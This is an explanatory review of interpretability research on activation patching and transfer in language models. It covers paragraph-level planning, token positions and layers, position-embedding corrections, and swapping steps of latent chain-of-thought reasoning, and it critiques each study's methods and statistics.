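| Empty prompt and one true word | 0.616 | 0.293 |
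| Empty prompt and two true words | 0.303 | 0.239 |
| Transferred activations | 0.214 | 0.210 |

The prompt with one true word is the baseline that best matches the information available from the top layer. The comparison slightly favors this baseline, because its prompt contains the original's actual first word, while the transferred run has to sample its own. The transferred texts are still much closer to the original, at a distance of 0.214 against 0.616. Most of this difference must come from the keys and values that later tokens attend to at the transferred position.

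The lead over two true words is much smaller. A t-test gave $t=-8.79$ and a p-value of about $3\times10^{-18}$, but the test treats the 1,000 texts as independent. They come from only 20 pairs of topics, and at a low temperature the 50 texts for each pair will be much alike. In the worst case, with 20 independent observations per condition and the same means and spreads, $|t|$ would be only about 1.25, which is not significant. The lead over one true word would still give a $|t|$ of about 5. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that the state carries more than the next token, but weaker evidence that it carries more than the next two.

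Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the first two tokens contain most, but not all, of the information. The averages are consistent with this, since two words remove 69% of the empty prompt's distance and the transfer removes 78%. Gemma would not reproduce its own paragraph exactly if it wrote a second one from the full original prompt. The experiment doesn't measure how close that second paragraph would come, so one can't tell how much 0.214 could be improved.

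The experiment also lacks a sham transfer, which would use activations from a different pair of topics. These would carry the form of a short informative paragraph but the wrong subject, so the distance of the resulting texts would show how much the form alone contributes.

### Failures on more complex topics

The researchers also informally tested dozens of more complex topics to see whether the state contained anything beyond the next word or two. They report that the state captured only part of the topic, and show three examples, each with three transferred outputs.

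When the source text is about alternative energy storage, all three outputs discuss alternative energy sources such as solar and wind power, but none mentions storage. When it is about recent findings in astrophysics, all three outputs are about artificial intelligence. The transferred state may have carried the form of a text about recent progress without its subject, and the model may then have filled in a common one.

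The third example, on renewable energy sources, is the most informative. All three outputs open with a phrase about what "is important to note". In two of them, the phrase begins a disclaimer of more than 20 words that never mentions energy, followed by "Renewable energy sources are becoming increasingly popular". Nothing else in the new run names that topic, so it must have come from the transferred position. These two outputs are better evidence against a first-word effect than a paragraph that opens with its own topic. But the third output goes on to discuss artificial intelligence in healthcare, and the researchers describe the case as very unusual.

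The transferred run should start with a word that had high probability in the source run, yet none of the six outputs on astrophysics and renewable energy starts with the same word as the original. The paper doesn't explain this mismatch. The originals may have been unlikely draws, or the informal runs may have differed from the main experiment.

### Ordinary documents and a longer scale

The two-topic prompts are artificial, since few people ask for two unrelated paragraphs of fixed length. The three original openings printed in the paper also all begin with the name of the topic, which makes the topic unusually easy to identify from the first words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) repeated the transfer on more ordinary documents in *ParaScopes*, using the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They call this version the Continuation ParaScope.

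To get varied texts, the researchers used Gemma 2 27B to turn passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, into writing requests. Each request gave a type of document, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama answered about a million of them. They split its answers into roughly 10 million paragraphs at every double newline, so a section heading can count as a paragraph.

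As before, the researchers saved the residual stream at a double newline, substituted it at the double newline of a blank prompt, and let Llama generate up to 128 tokens. The procedure needs no training, unlike the learned prompts in *Future Lens*.

They compared the result with several reference points. The lowest is the blank prompt without any transfer. The next are blank prompts with the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the true paragraph, excluding cases where those tokens would reveal more than half of it. The highest is a new version of the paragraph that Llama writes with the request and all earlier paragraphs in its context. This version differs from the original because the model samples its words, so its score is a more realistic ceiling than a perfect match.

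In longer documents, a paragraph about migraine triggers usually follows other paragraphs about migraines, so a state that only summarised the text so far would often produce the right subject. The 2024 experiment ruled this out by changing topic abruptly. Pochinkov and colleagues had already warned there that, in cohesive texts, it would be hard to separate the model's information about earlier text from its information about the next section. The new main comparison has no baseline for this, such as the similarity between each transferred text and the paragraph before the break.

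### The scores in Llama 3.2 3B

Pochinkov and colleagues scored the new texts in three ways. They computed cosine similarity with two embedding models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and the newer Qwen 3 Embedding 0.6B. They used BLEURT, a neural network trained on examples to rate how well a text matches a reference. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade each text against the original, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure for that combination.

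| Score | Blank prompt | Transfer | 5 true tokens | 10 true tokens | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, Qwen | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 | – | 0.82 |
| Cosine similarity, all-mpnet | – | 0.33 | 0.44 | – | 0.82 |
| BLEURT | 0.192 | 0.364 | 0.396 | – | 0.619 |
| Judge: related subject or closer | 4% | 43% | – | 51% | 99% |
| Judge: at least basic shared details | – | 52% | 55% | – | – |
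| Judge: details with supporting facts | – | 15% | 17% | – | 79% |

The raw numbers are hard to compare across metrics, but each can be rescaled so that the blank prompt scores 0 and the full context scores 1, as with the restoration score for logits. The transfer then scores $(0.43-0.20)/(0.82-0.20)=0.37$ on Qwen's similarity, 0.40 on BLEURT and 0.41 on the judge's subject score. On all three metrics, it closes about two fifths of the gap between the two prompts.

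The abstract of *ParaScopes* says that the methods decode the equivalent of five or more tokens of future context. This slightly overstates the result for the transfer, which scores a little below five true tokens wherever the paper gives both figures. The claim better fits the paper's other method, a trained linear map from the activations to a text autoencoder's vector, which reached a Qwen similarity of 0.55.

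The five-token equivalence is also an average over very different outcomes. The researchers read the outputs and found that some transfers missed the task completely while others continued quite accurately. The all-mpnet similarity has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so an average close to the five-token score doesn't mean that a typical state holds about five tokens' worth of information.

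### What the judge counts as a match

The judge received a written rubric and had to give brief reasons before each score. For the subject, the scale runs from 0 for unrelated fields, such as corporate law and particle physics, to 4 for an identical focus. A score of 2 is enough for the 43% in the table, and the rubric's example of it is a pair of neighbouring fields, history and archaeology. Two texts about ancient Mayans would score 3, and two about ancient Mayan architecture 4. (A score of −1 means that there was nothing to compare.)

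In 43% of transfers, the text was at least roughly on the right subject, but in a document that stays on one subject, memory of the earlier paragraphs could account for much of this. The detail scores are more specific to the paragraph. A score of 1 requires basic shared details, and a score of 2 requires shared details with some supporting facts. Of the transferred texts, 15% met the standard for a 2. Even with the full context, the model met it in only 79% of cases. The remaining 21% probably contain many details that depended on random sampling, which no state at the start of the paragraph could have determined.

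*ParaScopes* prints five randomly chosen examples, and they give a good idea of what a score like this stands for:

- The original explains how to understand migraine triggers. The transferred text also begins with "Understanding" but explains the importance of sleep.
- A report on a poetry conference in Toronto becomes a template for a conference report, with blanks for the year, the place and the field.
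- A paragraph on how startups and investors are preparing for new rules becomes one about quantum computing.
- A conclusion about meritocracy becomes a conclusion about nothingness.
- A quotation from a company president about self-storage becomes a bare heading, "Expected outcomes".

None of the five recovers the specific subject, but several keep the paragraph's role in the document, as an opening piece of advice, an event report or a closing summary. The meritocracy and nothingness paragraphs even begin with the same words, "In conclusion, the concept of". Revealing five tokens there would have added little, because a stock phrase reveals almost nothing about the subject. A heading such as "Understanding migraine triggers" reveals the whole subject in a few tokens, so the value of a revealed token depends heavily on the text.

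The linear map's texts matched the subject far more often than the transfer's (76% against 43%), but only 3% of them shared details with supporting facts, and they were less coherent. The judge's ratings can show this kind of difference, which a single similarity number can't. However, the ratings come from one model applying one rubric, and the paper doesn't report how often human readers would agree with them.

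### How much depends on the embedding model

The conditions rank in the same order under both embedding models, but the gaps between them differ. With full context, Llama scores 0.82 under both. The score for five true tokens falls from 0.50 with Qwen to 0.44 with all-mpnet, while the transfer's score falls from 0.43 to 0.33. The transfer therefore looks close to the five-token baseline with Qwen but clearly behind it with all-mpnet. Without a blank-prompt score for all-mpnet, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from a lower starting point.

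The 2024 experiment also used all-mpnet, so the results can be roughly compared. The transfer reached a similarity of about 0.79 in Gemma (a distance of 0.214) and 0.33 in Llama. Llama's much smaller size may explain part of this gap, but the baselines differed in the same direction. Gemma's texts reached a similarity of about 0.70 when given two true words, while Llama's reached only 0.44 when given five true tokens. The two-topic texts evidently had much more revealing openings, and their predictability probably helped the transfer too.

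Embedding models also tend to overweight the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared vectors that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produced for full texts and for their segments. The full-text vector had a similarity of 0.87 to the vector for the opening segment, 0.75 to the middle and 0.73 to the end. Part of this could reflect how people write, since openings often introduce what follows. To check this, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, shuffled the sentences before computing the vectors, and whichever sentence came first still received extra weight.

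Pochinkov and colleagues cite this bias as a possible confounder. Text that opens like the original scores higher, and the transferred run usually has a good chance of opening that way because the top layer provides the probabilities for the first token. A prompt with five true tokens guarantees an even longer match if the scored text includes those tokens. The bias therefore probably makes the transfer look too good compared with the blank prompt and too weak compared with the five-token prompt.

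Another of their measurements raises a similar doubt about scoring whole paragraphs by similarity. They added more and more of the true paragraph to the blank prompt. With 10 tokens, the model already wrote something very similar to the original, and 20 tokens did about as well as 100. Once the topic and direction are clear, Llama can fill in the rest and score well on similarity. A high score after a transfer could therefore come from a state that contains only the topic and direction, and nothing about the later sentences.

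### Whether this counts as planning

*ParaScopes* defines a model as planning at a given scale if its activations contain decodable information about content of that scale before the model generates it. Models meet this definition almost automatically. Pochinkov and colleagues chose it because an experiment can test it and because it avoids the question of whether a model plans in a human sense. They also warn that a powerful decoder may infer a plan from correlations when the activations contain no plan, and that a decoder's failure can't show that there is no plan.

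Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that taking successful decoding as proof of planning makes planning too easy to find, and they mention Pochinkov's work on paragraphs as an example. Their counterexample is a model that outputs the even numbers in order. A probe could predict its outputs many steps ahead, although counting by twos needs no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions instead. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later. The second, which they call backward planning, is that the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the target. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" later. The model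 would not need that representation to write "is", so this example would probably satisfy only the first condition.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. They found internal features that represent words like "accountant", and when they switched these off, the models correctly chose "an" less often. This is backward planning from one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the larger models often found a rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen saw no backward planning from the rhyme to the words before it.

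The paragraph transfers meet part of the first condition, because the transferred state causes another run to write about the topic. But they don't test the second condition, which would require showing that a point near the end of the paragraph shapes the sentences leading up to it. Comparing whole-paragraph vectors can't detect this, and a model that encodes only the paragraph's topic and first word could produce most of the similarity that the experiments found.

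The transfer shows that the state at the paragraph break is sufficient to supply the topic in an empty prompt, but not that it is necessary in the original one. In the source runs of both experiments, the request that names the topic stays in the context, and later tokens can attend to it directly. The state at the break may therefore be only a copy that the source run does not depend on. A test in an empty prompt cannot rule this out, because it removes the request and leaves the transferred state as the only source of the topic.

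This difference can be large in rhyming couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line from the state at the newline after the first. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes predicted the word much better from the newline than from later positions. They then replaced the newline state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

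Qwen and Llama kept using the word at the end of the first line, which was still in the prompt. Ma and Rui point out that a newline state can accumulate information about the rhyme through attention without any later computation using it. The test covers only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for Gemma runs from 48 to 78%, but the contrast between the models is clear. If the researchers had put the same newline states into an empty prompt, Qwen and Llama might well have used them, because the prompt would have contained no rhyme word.

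*What's the plan?* (2026) also requires both forward and backward planning, and finds evidence of both in rhymes for 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets are less favourable, so researchers who agree on the two conditions have reached different answers. A rhyme is also an easier target than a paragraph, because one word decides whether the model has reached it.

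*ParaScopes* also leaves the causal question open, and its discussion calls for more work on how far the signals are "strictly causal to model performance". The direct test, following Ma and Rui's design, would keep the full request and the first paragraph, replace only the activations at the double newline with those from a run with another pair of topics, and check which topic the second paragraph covers. If that paragraph stayed on the requested topic, the state at the break would be a readable copy of information that the model takes from elsewhere.

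## Which token positions and layers carry the next topic

The main results of both paragraph experiments come from transferring activations at the double newline alone, so they don't show whether neighbouring tokens would have worked as well or which of the transferred layers mattered.

Researchers may choose a position based on a hypothesis about the text, for instance that a model gathers information at a boundary token or at the last token of a name. This needs only one test but leaves the other positions untested. They may instead sweep every position, which takes many more transfers and makes it easy to mistake noise for a peak. With paired prompts, they can match positions by role, as Zhang and McCoy did when they moved the state at one sentence's subject to the subject of the other. Researchers can also add a token of their own and transfer the state there.

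### A sweep around the paragraph break

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues also tested each of the ten tokens on either side of the paragraph break. They switched from Llama to Gemma 2 9B for this test because they wanted to examine the full stop and the double newline after it separately, and Llama 3 merges them into one token. Gemma wrote two paragraphs on different topics. For each position, the researchers put the states from that token into the blank prompt and generated 64 continuations. They then used an embedding model to compare the continuations with both original paragraphs.

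In their main example, the first paragraph is about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture:

| Where the states came from | Similarity to the blockchain paragraph | Similarity to the architecture paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| The break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Tokens after the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

Across 20 topic pairs, the similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 (±0.08) before the break, 0.48 (±0.15) at the break and 0.65 (±0.12) after it. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the pairs, the rise at the break is about nine standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Pochinkov and colleagues call Gemma "relatively myopic" because it seems to plan little of the next paragraph until it reaches the break.

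The high scores after the break are unsurprising, because those tokens belong to the second paragraph. The state at the word "Mayan" encodes that word, whether or not the model planned anything.

The low scores before the break are harder to interpret. The transfer includes the top layer, so a state from the middle of a sentence makes the model continue that sentence, and the text will be mostly about blockchain even if the state also contains the next topic for later use. The full stop just before the break gives a cleaner test, because the model will most likely produce the newline next and can then start the second topic. However, the average of 0.12 includes both this token and those in mid-sentence. The sweep is good evidence of where the next topic starts to determine the output, but weaker evidence that earlier states don't contain it.

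### Newlines in other places

To test whether the jump at the break comes from the newline token itself or from its place in the text, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced other tokens within ten positions of the break with a double newline. They saved the states there and transferred them as before. Similarity to the second paragraph was highest at the original break (0.62 ± 0.14), compared with 0.45 ± 0.12 for a newline five tokens early and 0.31 ± 0.13 for one five tokens late.

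The researchers conclude that the newline can cause the model to form a plan in some cases but not generally. The effect appears fairly strong for early newlines. Ordinary tokens before the break averaged only 0.12, while a newline five tokens early reached almost three quarters of the score at the real break. This is probably because the source run's context still includes the request, which names both topics. Once a newline ends the first paragraph, even a few words too soon, attention can retrieve the second topic from the request. A newline inside the second paragraph scored lower, perhaps because there is no third topic to introduce.

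However, comparisons between the two tests are uncertain because the unchanged break scored 0.62 in this test and 0.48 in the main sweep, although the transfer should be the same. *ParaScopes* doesn't explain the gap. The tests may have used different texts or combined the scores of the 64 continuations differently. For example, taking the best score would give a higher result than taking the average. The 2024 experiment, also on Gemma 2 9B, scored higher than both tests, at about 0.79.

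### Mixing layers from two topics

To find out which layers matter at the break, Pochinkov and colleagues combined states from two runs. Both runs started with a paragraph about cleaning a house. The second paragraph was about polycystic kidney disease in run $A$ and monster trucks in run $B$. The researchers saved the states at the double newline in both runs and built a hybrid, with the lower layers from one run and the upper layers from the other:

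$$\tilde{h}^{k} = \begin{cases} h_A^{k} & \text{for } k \le K \\ h_B^{k} & \text{for } k > K \end{cases}$$

They put the hybrid into the blank prompt, let the model generate text, and measured which topic the text resembled more. They repeated the test with the boundary $K$ at every layer, and also ran it with $A$ and $B$ swapped.

Up to layer 25 of 42, the choice of source changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Between layers 25 and 35, the change was 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer added a separate jump of about 0.1. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the layers at roughly 60 to 80% of the model's depth contain most of the information relevant to planning.

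They attribute the jump at the output layer to the first generated token. The 2024 experiment controlled for the same first-word effect by using prompts with one or two true words. In the other layers, the hybrid shows where later tokens pick up the topic, because changing the source of layer 30 changes what those tokens can attend to in layer 31. The transferred states therefore have the most influence in layers 25 to 35, but the topic may reach the newline at a lower layer.

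This evidence comes from one pair of topics, so it can't show how much the range varies. The paper doesn't name the model used in this test, but 42 layers fit Gemma 2 9B rather than Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28. It also describes the sampling inconsistently, first giving 100 samples per configuration, then saying that the researchers generated 64 and compared the best-matching ones. If they used the best match, a single text about monster trucks among 64 could produce a high score.

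### A token added for the transfer

Words and punctuation already have functions in the text, which can complicate a transfer. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, instead appended a new token, absent from the models' training data, to multiple-choice questions. Each question came in two versions, one asking for the correct options and the other for the wrong ones. The researchers saved the states at the added token in one version and substituted them at the same token in the other, at layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B. The model then generated its reasoning and answer.

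Adding a token at the end does not change any of the question's states. When the researchers ranked the four answer letters directly by their scores, the added token changed accuracy on MedQA-CH, a set of Chinese medical exam questions, by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

The swap raised accuracy in all eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks and two versions of the prompt), by 0.9 to 4.4 points. On MedQA-CH, Qwen scored 77.1% when asked for the correct options and 74.4% when asked for the wrong ones. Moving states from the weaker prompt's run into the stronger one's raised the score to 80.3%, though it should have lowered the score if the swap transferred the source run's behaviour. The swapped run may benefit from combining two attempts at the same question, much as a vote does. The added token influences the answer, but the accuracy figures don't show that it carries the difference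 between the two instructions.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the token's states with random ones from the same layer. This changed the written answers far more, with a median similarity to the undisturbed answer of 0.62, compared with 0.88 for the swap. But unlike the swapped states, the random ones probably came from different questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. A control that swaps states between two paraphrases of the same instruction would isolate it. The researchers had such paraphrases but report no swap between them.

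Gao and colleagues also moved the added token before the answer options or before the whole question. More than 95% of the outputs were then incoherent or impossible to parse. They conclude that the token has to follow the complete question and its options. But a token in the middle of a prompt can alter every state after it, so the moved token may have caused some of the failures by itself. They report no runs with the token moved and nothing swapped.

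### Combining positions in a compressed prompt

In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) compressed an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" into one vector, a weighted sum of the states at all its tokens, so they didn't have to choose a single source position. A small trained network set the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took the states from layer 12 and inserted the vector at layer 2, over a placeholder token that replaced the instruction.

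On the eight tasks used in training, the model answered 85.4% of test prompts correctly with the vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with the bare placeholder. On three other tasks, it answered 63.0% correctly with the vector and 95.0% with the full instruction.

The weights indicate which tokens contributed most. In 100 rewordings of a question about a company's industry, the highest weight fell on "industry", "field" or "sector" in 85% of cases. Ardoin and colleagues also made a vector by hand for the task of naming capitals, using the base version of the model. Summing the states at three tokens ("capital", "city" and the final colon) gave 80.2% accuracy. A sum over all tokens, with weights that grew towards the end, gave 56.4%, and the two sums together gave 85.1%. A few tokens therefore carried most of what the model needed for this task.

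The researchers then varied the placeholder and the position of the vector. The choice of placeholder made little difference, as long as it was neutral and the tokenizer always treated it as one token. The position mattered more, and accuracy fell as they moved the vector away from the placeholder, towards either the start of the prompt or the model's answer. This may be partly because the vector overwrites nothing useful at the placeholder, but elsewhere it can overwrite part of the query or the formatting.

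### Matching length and index

Transferring activations between two full prompts requires a rule for which positions correspond. If the prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only a few of them, researchers can match positions by index. If one prompt has an extra token, every token after it shifts by one position, and copying from index 12 to index 12 may overwrite one word's activation with a different word's.

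Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, avoided this problem by patching only between prompts of equal length. They studied how models still answer correctly when a prompt is damaged by deleting words, replacing words, scrambling the letters within words or inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletions and insertions change the number of tokens, so for activation patching they used only replacements and scrambled words. They also dropped any remaining pair of unequal length.

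This keeps the positions comparable but narrows the sample. The patching results don't cover deletion, which was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage. Scrambled words can also split into more tokens than the originals, so the remaining pairs may not represent misspellings in general.

Within that sample, Garg and Beck found a shift towards the final position like the one in Zhang and McCoy's sentences. In a ten-layer model that they trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions had the larger effect. They measured the effect as the average absolute change in the right answer's logit, so a restoration that lowered the logit counted the same as one that raised it by the same amount.

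Gao and colleagues used paired instructions that differ in a single word, such as "correct" and "wrong". They put padding tokens in front of the shorter instruction so that the added token has the same index in both. The model's own position numbers match only if the software counts the padding, which some programs don't do.

Index matters because attention depends on the distance between tokens. Most current language models represent this distance with rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its index. For a query $q$ at index $m$ and a key $k$ at index $n$, the attention score depends on

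$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

where $R_n$ is the rotation for index $n$. Only the difference between the two indices affects the result.

A hidden state in the residual stream has no such rotation. If a researcher copies one from index 80 to index 1, the next layer computes a key from it and rotates that key for index 1. A token at index 2 then attends to the copied state as one position back, which is correct for the new prompt, so transfers into an empty prompt can work even when the source position was far into a text.

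The key-value cache usually stores keys with their rotation already applied. If the researcher copies a key from index 80 to index 1 unchanged, the token at index 2 computes its score as if the key were 78 positions ahead. That never happens in normal operation, because tokens in these models can't attend to later positions. To correct a key copied from index $s$ to index $n$, the researcher multiplies it by $R_{n-s}$. The values need no correction, because the model doesn't rotate them.

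A copied hidden state can still contain traces of its position in the source prompt, because the attention that shaped it depended on distances between tokens there. In models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token's embedding, the state encodes that position more directly.

### From a peak to a storage place

The model may store the same information at several positions, so the position and layer where a transfer has its largest effect may not be the only place that holds it. As with the paragraph break, a copy that works in an empty prompt may also be one that the source run never used. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may be spread over many tokens. Replacing several positions together can reveal copies that single replacements miss.

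Experiments on rhyme show that the effective position can vary. Ma and Rui found that rhymes depended on the newline state in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, where they traced the transfer of rhyme information to five attention heads. They say further experiments should test whether Gemma normally uses the rhyme information at the newline, or whether that information has an effect only when a researcher inserts it.

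*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a different position in small open models. The experiment suppressed internal features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for a different one, repeating this at each token of the prompt. In the main example, the probability of the new rhyme word stayed near $10^{-8}$ when the intervention was at any earlier token, but reached 0.457 when it was at the last token. The intervention had no effect at the newline, where researchers at Anthropic had located the plan in one of their own models. Intervening at the last token had the largest effect in 95 of 136 pairs of rhymes, so the position varied even within this experiment.

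A peak at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because improvisation could also produce it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model chooses the rhyme word only when it reaches the end of the line.

Gao and colleagues chose layers 11 to 20 in Qwen because the states for the two instructions were easiest to tell apart there. When they later compared swaps at different layers, the output probabilities shifted more at some layers outside this range, a mismatch that can occur with probes. The average shift, measured as KL divergence, was 1.49 for layers 11 to 20, 1.63 for layers 3 to 5, and 1.64 for layers 25 to 28. They still prefer the middle layers because the effects there were less extreme.

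The paper doesn't explain why swaps at early and late layers have almost the same effect, which is puzzling. Qwen has 28 layers, so a swap at layers 25 to 28 includes the top layer and should produce the other prompt's prediction. But after a swap at layers 3 to 5, the token can still attend to the original instruction in the remaining 23 layers.

Sweeps also raise a statistical problem. Suppose a researcher tests 21 positions, none of which has any real effect, and accepts results at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

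$$1 - 0.95^{21} \approx 0.66$$

Neighbouring positions usually give similar scores, which lowers the chance of a false positive, but sweeping dozens of layers as well raises it. The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.24% for 21 positions. The *ParaScopes* result at the paragraph break should pass easily, because the jump is large and the researchers had chosen that token in advance. A small peak at an unexpected token would need a second test on new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the real effect.

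Gao and colleagues took several precautions when choosing their layers. They chose them using 50 training examples and measured accuracy on separate test questions. They also shuffled the labels of the two instructions ten times and repeated the analysis, including the selection of the highest scores, and the separation stayed consistently low. Finally, they drew 500 random resamples from a larger set of 1,000 examples. Most of the top-ranked layers again fell between 11 and 20, but the best layer was 19 by one measure of separation and 12 by the other.

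## Swapping single steps of latent reasoning

In the experiments so far, each position holds a token. Some newer models also have positions that hold no text. Before answering, these models work on a problem in a short series of vectors, each of which is a step of computation. Researchers can move one of these vectors from a run on one problem to a run on another and check whether an intermediate result moves with it.

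### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Language models often solve multi-step problems more reliably if they first write out their reasoning, a technique called chain of thought. Each written token becomes the input at the next position. Generating these tokens takes time, and a single token can carry far less information than the hidden state that produced it.

Latent reasoning models skip the token. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model takes its top-layer state at one position and uses it directly as the input at the next. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe the procedure with a definition equivalent to

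$$z_k = h_{p_k-1}^{L}, \qquad e_{p_k} \leftarrow z_k$$

where $p_k$ is the position of latent step $k$, $L$ is the top layer, and $e_{p_k}$ is the input embedding, which would otherwise represent a token. After a fixed number of steps, six in most of the experiments below, the model returns to text and gives its answer.

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode the network writes out its reasoning. In student mode it produces a fixed number of latent vectors between an opening and a closing thinking marker. Training rewards correct answers in both modes and pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

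A latent step affects the rest of the run through two routes. Its top-layer state becomes the input of the next step, and its keys and values stay in the key-value cache, where every later step can attend to them. A researcher who changes one step must therefore decide whether to recompute the steps after it. If the model recomputes them, the experiment measures all the effects of the altered step, including those that pass through later steps. It measures only the altered step's direct effect on the answer if the later steps keep their old states.

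### Swapping an intermediate result

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with three layers and six latent steps on chains of multiplications. In the shortest version that needs an intermediate result, the model receives three numbers and has to compute

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" means that only the remainder after division by 50 counts. For the numbers 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 22 and the answer $s_3$ is 39. For 5, 2 and 4, they are 11 and 45. Both problems end in 4, so if a latent step carries the intermediate result, moving its state from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 39 to 45.

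The researchers built pairs of this kind, with the same final number but different intermediate results. They replaced the target run's residual stream with the state from the source run at each latent position, one position at a time. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Position of the swap | Answer changed | Changed to the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% |
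| Latent step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| Latent step 3 | about half | – |
| Latent step 5 | – | 0.5% |
| Latent step 6 and closing marker | – | 0% |

With 50 possible answers, a model that the swap had merely disrupted would rarely give the source's answer. The early states therefore carry the intermediate result in a form that the target run can use. At latent step 2, however, almost 20% of the swaps produced an answer that belonged to neither problem.

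The pairs share their final number, $x_3$, because it reaches the answer without passing through the latent steps. In a separate test, Liang and Pan corrupted $x_3$ and restored states from the uncorrupted run. Restoring any of the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The latent steps thus prepare $s_2$, and the answer position combines it with $x_3$.

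### Why the late swaps fail

Liang and Pan don't state outright whether the model recomputes the steps after a swap. They intervene with hooks, which are functions that overwrite an activation while the model runs, so it should. Their experiments with attention support this. They blocked the answer position from attending to the latent steps and both markers, which cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. Then they unblocked one position at a time:

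| Only position left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 97% |
| Latent step 3 | 94% |
| Latent step 4 | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 28% |
| Closing marker | 4% |

Swapping the state at the opening marker produced the source's answer in 90.1% of cases, even though the answer position gets almost nothing useful from that marker directly. The effect must have travelled through the latent steps, so the model must have recomputed them from the swapped-in state. The high score therefore measures the combined effect of that state and the steps recomputed from it, and would probably be close to zero if the later steps had kept their own states.

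The same table helps explain why swaps at steps 5 and 6 failed. Linear probes could recover the intermediate result from all six latent steps with almost perfect accuracy. But by step 5 the model has already stored usable copies of the result at steps 1 to 4. A swap at step 5 leaves these copies in the cache, and the answer position can read the original result from any of them. As in Zhang and McCoy's late-layer transfers, the failed swap therefore doesn't show that the state lacks the result. Swapping steps 1 to 5 together would test whether the earlier copies preserve the original answer, but Liang and Pan swapped only one position at a time.

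In problems with four or more multiplications, the researchers could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results from the latent steps. They attribute this to the modular arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for instance, leaves only five possible results, so many different earlier results lead to the same value and the model can solve the problem without distinguishing them. When they used a prime modulus such as 41, where multiplying by a nonzero number always keeps different results different, accuracy dropped and even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded. The swap figures apply only to the three-number problems.

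### Overwriting one step and recomputing the rest

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, make the recomputation explicit. They overwrite the state at step $t$ and let the model compute every later step $t'$ again:

$$\tilde{h}_{t'} = f_{t'}(\tilde{h}_{<t'}, x), \qquad t' > t$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $f_{t'}$ is the model's own computation at that step, and the tilde marks states from the altered run. In their main test, they replaced the state with zeros rather than a state from a source run, so the test can show that the answer depends on a step, but not what the step contains. They counted any change in the answer as a flip.

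The experiments covered Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each with six latent steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, several models changed 10 to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The middle steps often mattered most. Coconut models generally changed more answers than CODI models with the same base model, and models with stronger base models changed fewer.

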